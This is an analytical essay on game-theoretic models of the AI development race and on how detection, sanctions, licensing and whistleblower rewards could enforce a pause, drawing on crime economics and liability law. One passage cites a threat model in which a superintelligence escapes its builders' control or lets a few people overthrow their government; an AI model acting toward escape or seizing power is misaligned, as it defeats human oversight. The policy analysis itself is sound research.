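A mutual pause is stable if building alone is worth less than 0. That requires qD to exceed (1 − q)W, which rearranges to

q > W / (W + D)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Ash's figure of 50 percent is the threshold when doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. The formula does not include the harm of losing to a rival, so fear of the rival's victory can't by itself turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

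That fear does affect how much trust a pause requires. With W = 10, D = 90 and a 12 percent chance of doom, building alone is worth −2, so a mutual pause is stable. But if the rival builds, a state does 8.8 better by building too, so it should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 81 percent likely to pause. At a 20 percent chance of doom, the required confidence falls to 44 percent, or 62 percent if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. So when the danger is only just above the threshold, a mutual pause can be an equilibrium and still collapse if either state has modest doubts about the other.

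The ratio of D to W is also open to dispute. A commenter pointed out that the gain from winning could exceed the loss from doom for someone who expects the winner to control resources far beyond Earth, and that a leader might hope to escape ageing. If the gain is three times the loss, the threshold is 75 percent. The basic model also favors building by assuming that only the winner's system can cause doom, so a second builder adds no danger. The author notes that if a loser's system could also cause it, pausing can be the best choice even against a rival that builds.

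*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions of people who want to race and concludes that states face a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that powerful could also overpower the state that built it if it escaped control, and if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other state gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will.

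In another, less encouraging example of theirs, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Chinese success would be as bad as losing control, a government concerned with its own survival will build it. An agreement would have to bring the chance of Chinese development below 10 percent to change that decision.

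Katzke and Futerman would do this through verification, which makes cheating visible without changing the payoffs. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Yet the first of their three dangers, a rival's attack on data centres, would change them. Because the rival chooses whether to attack and can target the state that is racing, the attack is a sanction, although they present it as a danger of the race.

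### Leaders, laggards and four possible worlds

The models so far treat the two sides as equals. Roussel and colleagues let one lead. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence at C. A racing state's safety level s is 0.85, which reflects its 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Let P be the chance that the rival wins when both behave alike, and w the winner's advantage, which is 1 when the loser gets nothing. A state prefers to hold back when:

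the rival holds back: C ≥ wP(1 − e^−b) / (1 − s) − 1

the rival races: C ≥ swP(e^b − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

Here b measures how far racing improves the odds of winning. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty in the contest. Each combination of thresholds gives one of four "worlds". The examples in this table use w = 1 and σ = 0.1:

| World | Stable outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, C below 1.6 |
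| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Equal states, C from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, C above 8.9 |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Leader wins 90 percent of even contests, C from 1.0 to 3.7 |

Doubling σ lowers the thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas, it determines how reliably the more capable side wins, so cutting safety gives less of an advantage when σ is higher.

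Trust helps least in the Subversion world, where the leader is already holding back and the laggard races because it sees this as its chance to overtake. More reassurance would not change the laggard's choice, but a larger share of the benefits might. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the laggard in the example joins the pause once C reaches about 2.3, instead of 3.7. A penalty for racing would also help, but the model doesn't include one.

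In RAND's model, somebody always wins the race, so two equal states lose much less by pausing than they would if nobody built superintelligence. The thresholds for a real moratorium could be quite different.

### Hidden progress and slow news

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* gives exact conditions under which profit-seeking firms can keep to a safe pace. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the safe pace as a fraction of full speed. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does.

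When the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from an equal start is not. Between that level and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. The first cutoff comes from comparing racing together with pacing together. The second applies to a firm whose rival will race anyway, so the danger must be greater before slowing down is worthwhile. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research raises the safe pace to 0.9 of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm then loses little growth by holding back.

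Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if firms discover each other's hidden progress soon enough. With the same values, g = 0.5, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3 a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about a month when the hazard is 0.6 a year and about seven months when it is 0.9. These hazards are very high (the lower one means a 45 percent chance of disaster within a year), so the comparison between the two delays is more informative than their lengths. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay, and the firms don't need to threaten each other. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even if disclosure is very fast.

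A second model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), starts from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but called an enforceable agreement "very hard", and the paper asks why. In the model, two firms advance until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier further. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and follow.

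If the news arrives after a random delay, the firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to its rival's risks until the rival finds out. With slow enough news, never stopping becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. In the paper's main example, with hazard λ and discount rate r, this happens when the average delay exceeds

(λ − α + β) / (rα)

With λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the limit is 15 units of time, although racing would bring disaster after one unit on average. Very slow monitoring is enough here because the danger is so extreme. When news arrives within the limit, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, so both may continue for a while after they should have stopped.

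The result changes if a firm suspects that its rival is irrational and will never stop. With the same values and an average delay of 2, if each firm thinks the other is less than about 9 percent likely to be rational, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping at once and never stopping are both equilibria. Above 17 percent, two rational firms become increasingly unlikely to race forever.

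Transparency can keep firms from stopping, because a firm that gets news quickly loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. If both firms wait, neither stops. At 8 percent trust, shortening the average delay below about 2.3 units eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6. This problem arises when trust is low, which is also when people are most likely to call for monitoring.

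### People playing the race

All these models assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round a player chose safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and earned more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. A single round paid at most 2.4. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

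Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely in the 90 percent group than in the 60 percent group. They found no difference between the two, and a separate test of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The comparison with the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, is unclear because one passage reports less unsafe play in that group than in the others, while the regression estimates indicate more.

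The best predictor of unsafe play was the opponent's previous move. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had played unsafe in the previous round. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, being ahead was associated with less unsafe play, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses, and the simpler analyses gave an estimate with the opposite sign. The researchers planned neither test in advance and caution against reading the results as cause and effect.

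The payoffs may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, that round carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback. Playing one unsafe round is worth about 99, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout. The setback works like a penalty proportional to the offence, which does little to deter slight cheating when a slight lead wins everything. The players could see every move, but they could punish an opponent only by playing unsafely themselves.

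### What shared danger leaves out

Most of the theoretical replies defend restraint by assuming that the race is more dangerous for everyone. They answer the claim that building is always the dominant strategy, but penalties get little more attention in them than in the arguments they criticise. The main exception is the threat to resume the race, which appears in RAND's repeated game and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Other researchers have modelled sanctions on unsafe developers, and Gan has modelled agreements between rivals.

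In RAND's model, a sanction would work as Tan's liability does, because only a country that accelerates would face it. In the example with a shared cost of 10, accelerating gains a country 6 if its rival stays at baseline and 16 if its rival accelerates. Raising the shared cost removes the first gain but never the second. If each country that accelerates also expects to lose 7 through sanctions, mutual baseline development becomes stable. If the expected loss is 17, baseline is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither country has to trust the other in order to hold back.

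Shared danger also restrains only those who believe in it. Roussel and colleagues argue that belief is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, but they concede that competition still dominates. Concern would also have to be high enough in every state able to build. In the stag hunt example with W = 10 and D = 90, if one government puts the chance of doom at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent, the sceptical government expects to gain 5 by building alone and does better still by building if its rival builds. It therefore builds, and the worried government expects this and builds too. An expected sanction of more than 5 on any state that builds would make a mutual pause stable without changing the sceptic's view of the danger.

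## Why enforcement is left out of these arguments

Both the impossibility arguments and the replies to them contain little about penalties, though the amount varies. The table below compares twelve works, from forum posts to economics papers, including two older ones. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled rivals who race for AI supremacy and choose whether to follow safety procedures. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) compared several simple race games and argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly.

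"Yes" means that the term is part of the main argument or calculation. "In words" means that the authors discuss it only outside the calculation. "Ruled out" means that they argue it could not work. An assertion without a supporting argument counts as "no".

| Argument or model | Can players stop? | Detection | Sanctions | Verification | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
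| Kennard (2026) | Yes | After revision | After revision | No | No |
| Ash (2026) | Yes | No | Ruled out | No | No |
| *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ruled out | No |
| Grace (2022) | Yes | No | In words | No | In words |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) | Yes | No | In words | In words | No |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) | No | No | No | No | No |
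| Han and colleagues (2019) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Katzke and Futerman (2024) | Yes | In words | In words | In words | No |
| Abraham and colleagues (2025) | No | In words | Yes | In words | No |
| Tan (2025) | Delay only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) | Slow down only | Yes | Yes | In words | No |

Only some of these arguments leave out enforcement. Of the twelve, six include a sanction in the calculation and four include the chance or speed of detection. Four of the six research models have a sanction, but only two of the six posts and essays do, and Kennard added one only after a reader objected. Han and colleagues included both detection and a penalty in 2019, before any of the posts and essays in the table appeared. Abraham and colleagues also cite a 2021 model by Han and three co-authors that includes rewards, punishments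 and sanctions between competitors, as well as later models that vary the cost of computing power or what rivals know about each other.

Most of the research models, like RAND's, instead leave out the option to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Racing to Ruin*, firms can stop for good, but nobody penalises a firm that carries on. Only Kennard's revised formula and *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* include the option to stop, detection and a sanction, and both authors conclude that AI development cannot be stopped. So two of the four impossibility arguments in the table consider enforcement, although in Kennard's the penalty arrives too late to matter. Nearly all the works, including most of the replies, leave out norms. Twelve hand-picked works can't show how common any of this is in the wider debate.

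### Reasons the authors give

Several authors explain why their models are sparse. Han and colleagues describe theirs as a baseline for predicting when unsafe development will occur and when it will harm society, which researchers can then use to test regulation. Abraham and colleagues want to distinguish the dangers of the technology itself from those created by incentives, which cooperation might remove. Both aims require modeling the race with little or no intervention.

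That doesn't fully explain what RAND's model leaves out. Abraham and colleagues list eleven assumptions that later work could change, including equal payoffs, complete information and the limit of two players. They don't list the assumption that there are no sanctions from outside the game. They do discuss punishment elsewhere, writing that it works only if countries can detect cheating.

Some of the replies leave out penalties because their authors think restraint can work without them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* says that in a stag hunt a treaty "doesn't need enforcement, strictly speaking". In *The Selfish Moratorium*, Roussel and colleagues argue that under some conditions a moratorium is "not a moral concession". Anyone who wants to show that self-interest is enough to produce restraint has a reason to leave out both penalties and norms, because adding them would weaken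 the demonstration.

A lack of data is a less convincing reason. Han and colleagues note that data on the AI race are hard to obtain, but they treat this as a reason to build a model. They include a probability of detection anyway and try different values for it. Researchers also include other terms without having data for them. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year, but the prize in their model is a letter with no figure attached. Grace says the numbers in the essay's games are "made up". A modeller could treat the chance of being caught the same way.

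### What the form of the game excludes

Enforcement may also be left out because of the kind of game these arguments use, though this is an inference from a textbook definition and the authors don't offer it as a reason. Game theorists call a game non-cooperative when the players cannot make binding agreements. Modelling AI development as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma therefore excludes both an enforceable treaty and later retaliation. It still allows penalties, because a modeller can subtract an expected fine from the payoff for building without changing the kind of game.

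The story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name includes an enforcer. Econlife's *When AI Meets the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) applies the game to an AI pause and explains it with two arrested burglars, who are held apart and know the punishments they face. The authorities set the sentences so that each burglar does best to confess. AI versions of the game replace the prisoners with companies or states and usually leave out the authorities, even though a government could set penalties so that each company does best to hold back.

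The origins of the models may also help explain the omission, though this is conjecture. Abraham and colleagues trace their model to work on arms races by Thomas Schelling, Glenn Snyder, Robert Jervis and others. That work starts from states with no authority above them, which may discourage modellers from adding one. It does allow for agreements, and Abraham and colleagues note that states often escape such dilemmas by widening the range of choices. A model based on economists' models of patent races would also have no obvious place for an enforcer, because in those models companies compete to be first with an invention and nobody tries to forbid the competition.

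### From "without intervention" to "cannot"

A model without intervention predicts what players will do if nobody changes their payoffs. To conclude that AI cannot be stopped, one must also assume that nobody can change them. In the earlier RAND example, a large enough sanction on any country that accelerates reverses the outcome. The prediction for the game without the sanction is correct, but it is not evidence about whether anyone could impose one.

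Abraham and colleagues do not make this assumption. They write that incentives will favour acceleration "until coordination mechanisms are designed" on the basis of shared knowledge of the dangers, and they suggest that changing the payoffs could help countries escape the race. On a related problem, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that companies will find it profitable to deploy AI systems whose work nobody has checked, because the companies keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. They write that "left unmanaged", this pulls the economy towards high output and declining human control. But they say the outcome is "not inevitable", and they propose liability rules that would make companies bear more of the risk.

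This qualification is easily lost. In the post quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ash concludes, "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." Ash argues mostly from the current payoffs and spends one sentence on whether anyone could enforce a treaty. Econlife calls a pause a "classic prisoner's dilemma quandary" but still asks how to design a pause, so the label does not always lead to Ash's conclusion. People may pick up the models' predictions and forget the conditions attached to them, but Ash cites no model in the quoted passage, and nobody seems to have traced how the argument spreads.

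### Belief in inevitability

Grace explains more directly why a penalty might seem too minor to include. In Grace's experience, people who worried about AI tended to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited. They considered a regulation worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project, and they thought any finite economic penalty was nothing compared with the incentives to build. Grace calls this explanation a "weak guess" and "very possibly an unfair diagnosis".

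Some later arguments fit the description. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a freeze on AI development "fails the moment one suspects defection". But in the earlier stag hunt with a 20 percent chance of doom, a pause could survive even if each state thought the other was slightly more likely to cheat than not.

Grace also argues against inevitability itself. People pursue very few of the technologies they could build. Some would be useless to their makers, and Grace counts among these any AI that would probably destroy whoever built it. Caution has held back others that are valuable. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification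 of people, even though they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

Progress can be slow even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think. The penicillin case is only modest evidence about AI, because few people in the 1930s knew what the mould was worth, whereas AI companies can describe what they hope to gain and are already spending heavily to get it.

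Grace also does not accept that racing is always the best response to a rival who races. In one of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and each side's safety work also protects the other, at half strength. If unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and the rival puts everything into speed, then with the other values Grace chose, the best response is to put everything into safety. This reduces the chance of being first from 50 percent to zero, but making the rival's system safer is worth more than winning with an unsafe one. Grace does not think the models are very good, and claims only that whether racing is best depends on many uncertain quantities.

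Grace also objects to careless use of the word "we". If the United States would limit AI but fears that China would press ahead, China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to agree. An argument written only from the American side leaves out this option.

Historical memory may make technology look more inevitable than it is. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) surveys technologies that states or companies delayed, abandoned or never built, including several that people at the time thought were inevitable. Maas argues that people remember new weapons and failed treaties better than cancelled projects. People may also assume that a cancelled technology would never have worked, which preserves the belief that states build whatever they can. Maas did not measure how much memory affects these beliefs.

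Maas also warns against too much optimism. Some past restraint was easier because a technology had no profitable uses during its development, belonged to a single institution or aroused public aversion, and Maas thought these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. The public may now be more favourable to restraint. In a February 2026 Pew poll cited in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly.

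### The interests of those who are racing

Companies that want to keep building AI benefit if the public believes nobody can stop them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes an American narrative that a race with China is already under way, and quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such interests may help explain why the impossibility argument is so widely repeated, but they are a poor explanation for why it omits enforcement and deterrence. The people whose habits Grace criticised were worried about AI. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* professes a wish for AI to go well and says it is meant to encourage debate.

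Those racing to develop AI also have mixed interests. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the call came days after the company reportedly filed to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A motive for making an argument isn't evidence that the argument is wrong.

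### When a modeller may drop the term

A simple model may rightly leave out a quantity close to zero. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* openly applies this reasoning to detection. Secret nuclear programmes leak evidence that accumulates over time, but the paper argues that secret AI work leaks almost none. If that is right, arguments that ignore detection lose very little accuracy.

Whether the chance of detection is small enough to ignore depends on the other numbers. Suppose the earlier company, for which building was worth 23 without enforcement, faces a penalty of 40 and a government that closes every project it detects before the project can succeed. A 5 percent chance of detection lowers the value of building to about 20, so leaving it out does not change the decision. Above about 37 percent, the company does better not to build, and leaving detection out gives the wrong answer.

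The type of penalty matters too. In Han and colleagues' model, an unsafe player who is found out earns nothing for that round but can still win the full prize. In one of their short races, a round is worth at most 4, and an unsafe player needs about 67 rounds to win a prize of 10,000. A player caught in every round would lose at most about 270. Detection therefore has little effect in this race, and the conditions that Han and colleagues derive for short races include the risk of a setback and the speed gained by skipping safety, but not the chance of being found out. In a race of a million steps, where the rounds matter more than the prize, a high enough chance of being found out makes unsafe play rare.

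A forecast of what companies will do next year can reasonably use today's chance of being caught, which may well be close to zero if no law forbids what they are doing. But anyone claiming that no authority could stop them has to consider how high the chance of being caught and the penalty could become under laws and treaties that do not yet exist. An argument that omits detection and penalties is incomplete, though its conclusion may still be true. Its defenders would have to show that both would remain too weak even if governments seriously tried to enforce the rules.

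## Detection and sanctions against companies and individuals

Within its own borders, a government can raise both the chance of detection and the penalty. How far it has to raise them is an old question in the economics of crime. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Let Y be the gain from the offence, p the chance of conviction and f the punishment, expressed in money. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, the offence is worth Y − pf, so deterrence requires

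p × f > Y

If the gain from a violation is 100 and the chance of conviction is 5 percent, the punishment has to exceed 2,000 to deter the violation. At 50 percent, it only has to exceed 200.

Becker's formula lets a convicted offender keep the gain. As in the earlier example, a smaller penalty is enough if detection ends the project before it pays. The table gives the penalty needed in each case, as a multiple of what the project would be worth without enforcement:

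| Chance of detection | Offender keeps the gain | Detection ends the project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 19 |
| 33% | 3 | 2 |
| 71% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Becker noted that a government interested only in deterrence could make conviction almost certain and set the punishment above the gain from the offense. But police and courts cost money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those enormously. This policy fails for an AI company because there is a limit to what it can pay.

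### How the chance of detection adds up

A burglar is exposed for minutes, while a frontier AI project may run for years. Suppose inspectors have a 5 percent chance of discovering a secret project in any one month, independently of the other months. The chance that they discover it within n months is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of detection is 26 percent after six months, 46 percent after a year and 71 percent after two years. Without enforcement, the company in the earlier example gained 23 from building. It faced a penalty of 40 if the government closed its project. It would therefore give up any project that needed nine months or more.

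The independence assumption matters. If half of all secret projects have a 10 percent monthly chance of discovery and the other half are undetectable, the average in the first month is still 5 percent, but inspectors find only 46 percent of the projects in two years. Faster development also makes discovery less likely. If every project has a 5 percent monthly chance of discovery, a technical advance that shortens the work from 24 months to six lowers the total chance from 71 percent to 26 percent.

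The monthly chance of detection rises with the number of people who know about the project. If each of 50 people has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given month, the chance that somebody does is about 5 percent. With 500 people it is about 39 percent. Suppliers could also report it, since a large project needs chips, buildings and electricity from other companies. If staff account for a 5 percent monthly chance, the electricity supplier for 3 percent and the chip seller for 2 percent, the total is almost 10 percent a month and 91 percent over two years. These figures are invented, and head counts can overstate the risk, because the company can hire people who believe in the project, tell most of them only part of the plan, and make all of them afraid to talk.

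Research on corporate fraud suggests that staff are important detectors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator responsible, 7 percent. Outsiders have to look for evidence that employees come across in their ordinary work.

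Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to report fraud. Under a federal law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Without such a payment, reporting leaves many employees worse off. Of those who gave their names, 82 percent alleged that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. A government that wanted AI engineers to report secret projects would probably have to pay them. Since a secret project may produce no stolen money to recover,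 the government would need another source of funds.

### How much corporate fraud goes undetected

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large listed American companies had been Andersen's clients. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, new auditors, journalists and investors examined those companies far more closely than others. Earlier studies and the paper's own comparison suggested that Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies. So if more old frauds then surfaced at Andersen's clients than elsewhere, the difference shows how many normally stay hidden.

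The best estimate was that only one third of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. This is an upper bound, since even the intense scrutiny after Enron may have missed some. The researchers also estimated that 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. (Nearly all such cases end in settlements, so these are strictly alleged frauds.)

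A one-third chance of detection over two years is about 1.7 percent a month. At that rate the company in the example would still build, although building would be worth only 2 instead of 23. Fraud is only a rough guide to secret AI development, which could be easier or harder to detect. Falsifying accounts takes few people and no extra electricity, so a large training run should be easier to find. But investors who lose money in a fraud have a reason to investigate, and a secret AI project may have no victims until it is finished.

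### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence*, a chapter that draws on his 2013 review of the evidence, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Studies of harsher sentences have mostly found little or no deterrent effect. In Florida, offending did not fall detectably at age 18, when young people begin to face adult courts and much harsher sentences. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law did somewhat better. People with two strikes, who risked 25 years or more in prison for a third, had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people with one, but the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

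In a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay. Even a certain punishment has to be unpleasant to deter people, but it does not have to be extreme.

Nagin suggests that certainty of punishment deters more than severity because arrest itself brings disgrace and the loss of a job, whatever the sentence. In Becker's model, offenders who respond more to certainty must enjoy risk. Neither explanation obviously applies to a company's board, but there is a simpler reason to expect the same pattern in AI projects. Where detection ends the project, a higher chance of detection makes the penalty more likely and the prize less likely, while a higher penalty only increases the loss for those who are caught. Take the earlier company with a 50 percent chance of detection, for which building was worth −8.5.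 Raising that chance by a tenth, to 55 percent, lowers the value by 3.15, whereas raising the penalty by a tenth lowers it by only 2. Even a board that does not enjoy risk should therefore respond more to detection.

The evidence on companies themselves is thinner. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of efforts to deter corporate crime. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and the results were inconsistent. Punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect, but combinations of measures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. The paper recommends regular inspections combined with some cooperation or education. Few of the offences in such studies can have offered a gain as large as a decisive AI system would, so this evidence is more useful for choosing among methods than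 for predicting whether they would work.

### When a company cannot pay

The main difficulty with fines is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens liability. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it stands to lose only its $100 million.

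The same limit applies to fines for building forbidden AI. Suppose the prize is 1,000, the company owns 50, and the government fines violators but lets them keep what they have built. Even if the government catches every violator, building is still worth 950. Raising the fine from 50 to 5,000 changes nothing, because the company can't pay more than the 50 it owns. An AI company's stock market value can overstate what it could pay, since much of that value may be the expected prize, which would disappear if the government closed the project.

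Changing the liability rule helps more with safety than with enforcing a ban. Suppose an accident would cost the public 1,000, and precautions costing 20 would cut its probability from 10 to 5 percent. The precautions are worthwhile because they prevent an expected loss of 50. A company that owns 300 and must pay for any accident won't take them, because they reduce its expected payment by only 15. If it owes nothing when it has taken proper care, the precautions eliminate its expected payment of 30, so it takes them. Shavell proves that this second rule, called negligence, generally induces proper care at lower levels of wealth than the first rule does. But it doesn't discourage a company from taking on a dangerous activity, because a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

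Governments can also require money or insurance before granting a licence. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), such requirements can improve decisions about whether to take on a dangerous activity, but may exclude small companies that ought to be allowed in. Compulsory insurance gives a company more reason to be careful if the insurer can observe what it does, and less reason if the insurer cannot. Insurers also have limited assets, and none could pay for a global catastrophe caused by AI.

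Licensing is more promising as a way to make violations easy to identify. If every large training run needs a licence, the authorities can act against an unlicensed one without waiting for harm or proving that the system is dangerous. They can also require chip sellers and data centres to ask to see the licence. Shavell pointed out in 1986 that safety regulation is only as good as the regulator's ability to write suitable rules, which is a serious limitation in a field that changes quickly.

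#### Penalties for individuals

The people who make a company's decisions each expect only a small part of the prize. Suppose an executive would receive 1 percent of the 1,000, or 10, and has a 71 percent chance of being caught before the project succeeds. A personal penalty that the executive considers as bad as losing just over 4 is enough to deter. A smaller penalty would deter an engineer who could earn nearly as much in a lawful job. If a company promises to reimburse its employees' fines, the threat of prison can still deter them. Shavell lists imprisonment among the remedies for offenders with too few assets, but notes that it is expensive for society.

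Personal liability can also improve detection. In the fraud cases, Dyck and colleagues found that many employees who reported wrongdoing gained mainly by avoiding legal liability for their own part in it. A law that punished participants but exempted those who came forward would give employees the same incentive to report. Without the exemption, those who had already broken the law would have a reason to keep quiet.

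Founders are harder to deter. They may own a large share of the company, and some may believe that their system would cure diseases or save humanity from a worse system. A longer sentence will not deter someone who would accept prison for that belief. But founders cannot build a frontier system alone, and most of the people they need probably have more ordinary motives.

#### Taking away the prize

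As the earlier examples showed, losing the prize deters a company far more than a fine does. Seizing the prize after the company succeeds also partly solves the judgment-proof problem, because the company then owns something valuable, but this works only if the law can still be enforced by then. Halting a project early doesn't depend on that, and it also prevents whatever harm the finished system would have done.

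Halting a project also deters its investors, even if the company has no money left to pay a fine. Suppose a two-year project costs 300 and is certain to return 1,000 unless it is stopped. Without enforcement, investors make 700. With a 5 percent chance of closure each month, their expected return falls to 292, which is less than they put in. This works because frontier projects are expensive. If the same project cost 100, it would still be worth funding, and a company with no costs to recover and only 50 in assets to lose would be deterred only if the chance of closure over the whole project were about 95 percent.

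At lower rates of detection, too many projects would escape unless something else discouraged people from starting them. If ten companies each tried the two-year project, inspectors with a 5 percent chance of detecting each one per month would miss about three on average. Penalties for individuals and losses for investors help by reducing the number of attempts that inspectors have to catch.

### Sanctions in models of an AI race

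The models that Han and several co-authors published between 2019 and 2021 also suggest that stopping or slowing a violator works better than taking its money. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is earning more. A developer who skips safety work moves s times as fast as a careful one but has a probability r of a setback that wipes out its earnings. If the race is short and the prize large, Han and colleagues find three zones. The percentages here are for s = 1.5:

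| Risk of setback | Conduct that spreads | Conduct that pays developers more as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/s (33%) | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Between the two limits | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 1 − 1/(3s) (78%) | Safe | Safe |

The first limit depends on which behavior pays the group more. When everyone is unsafe, developers win prizes s times as quickly but keep them only with probability 1 − r, so safety pays the group more when (1 − r)s is less than 1. The second limit depends on how each type of developer fares against both types. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one. Before allowing for speed and setbacks, the unsafe developer's total is three times the safe developer's.

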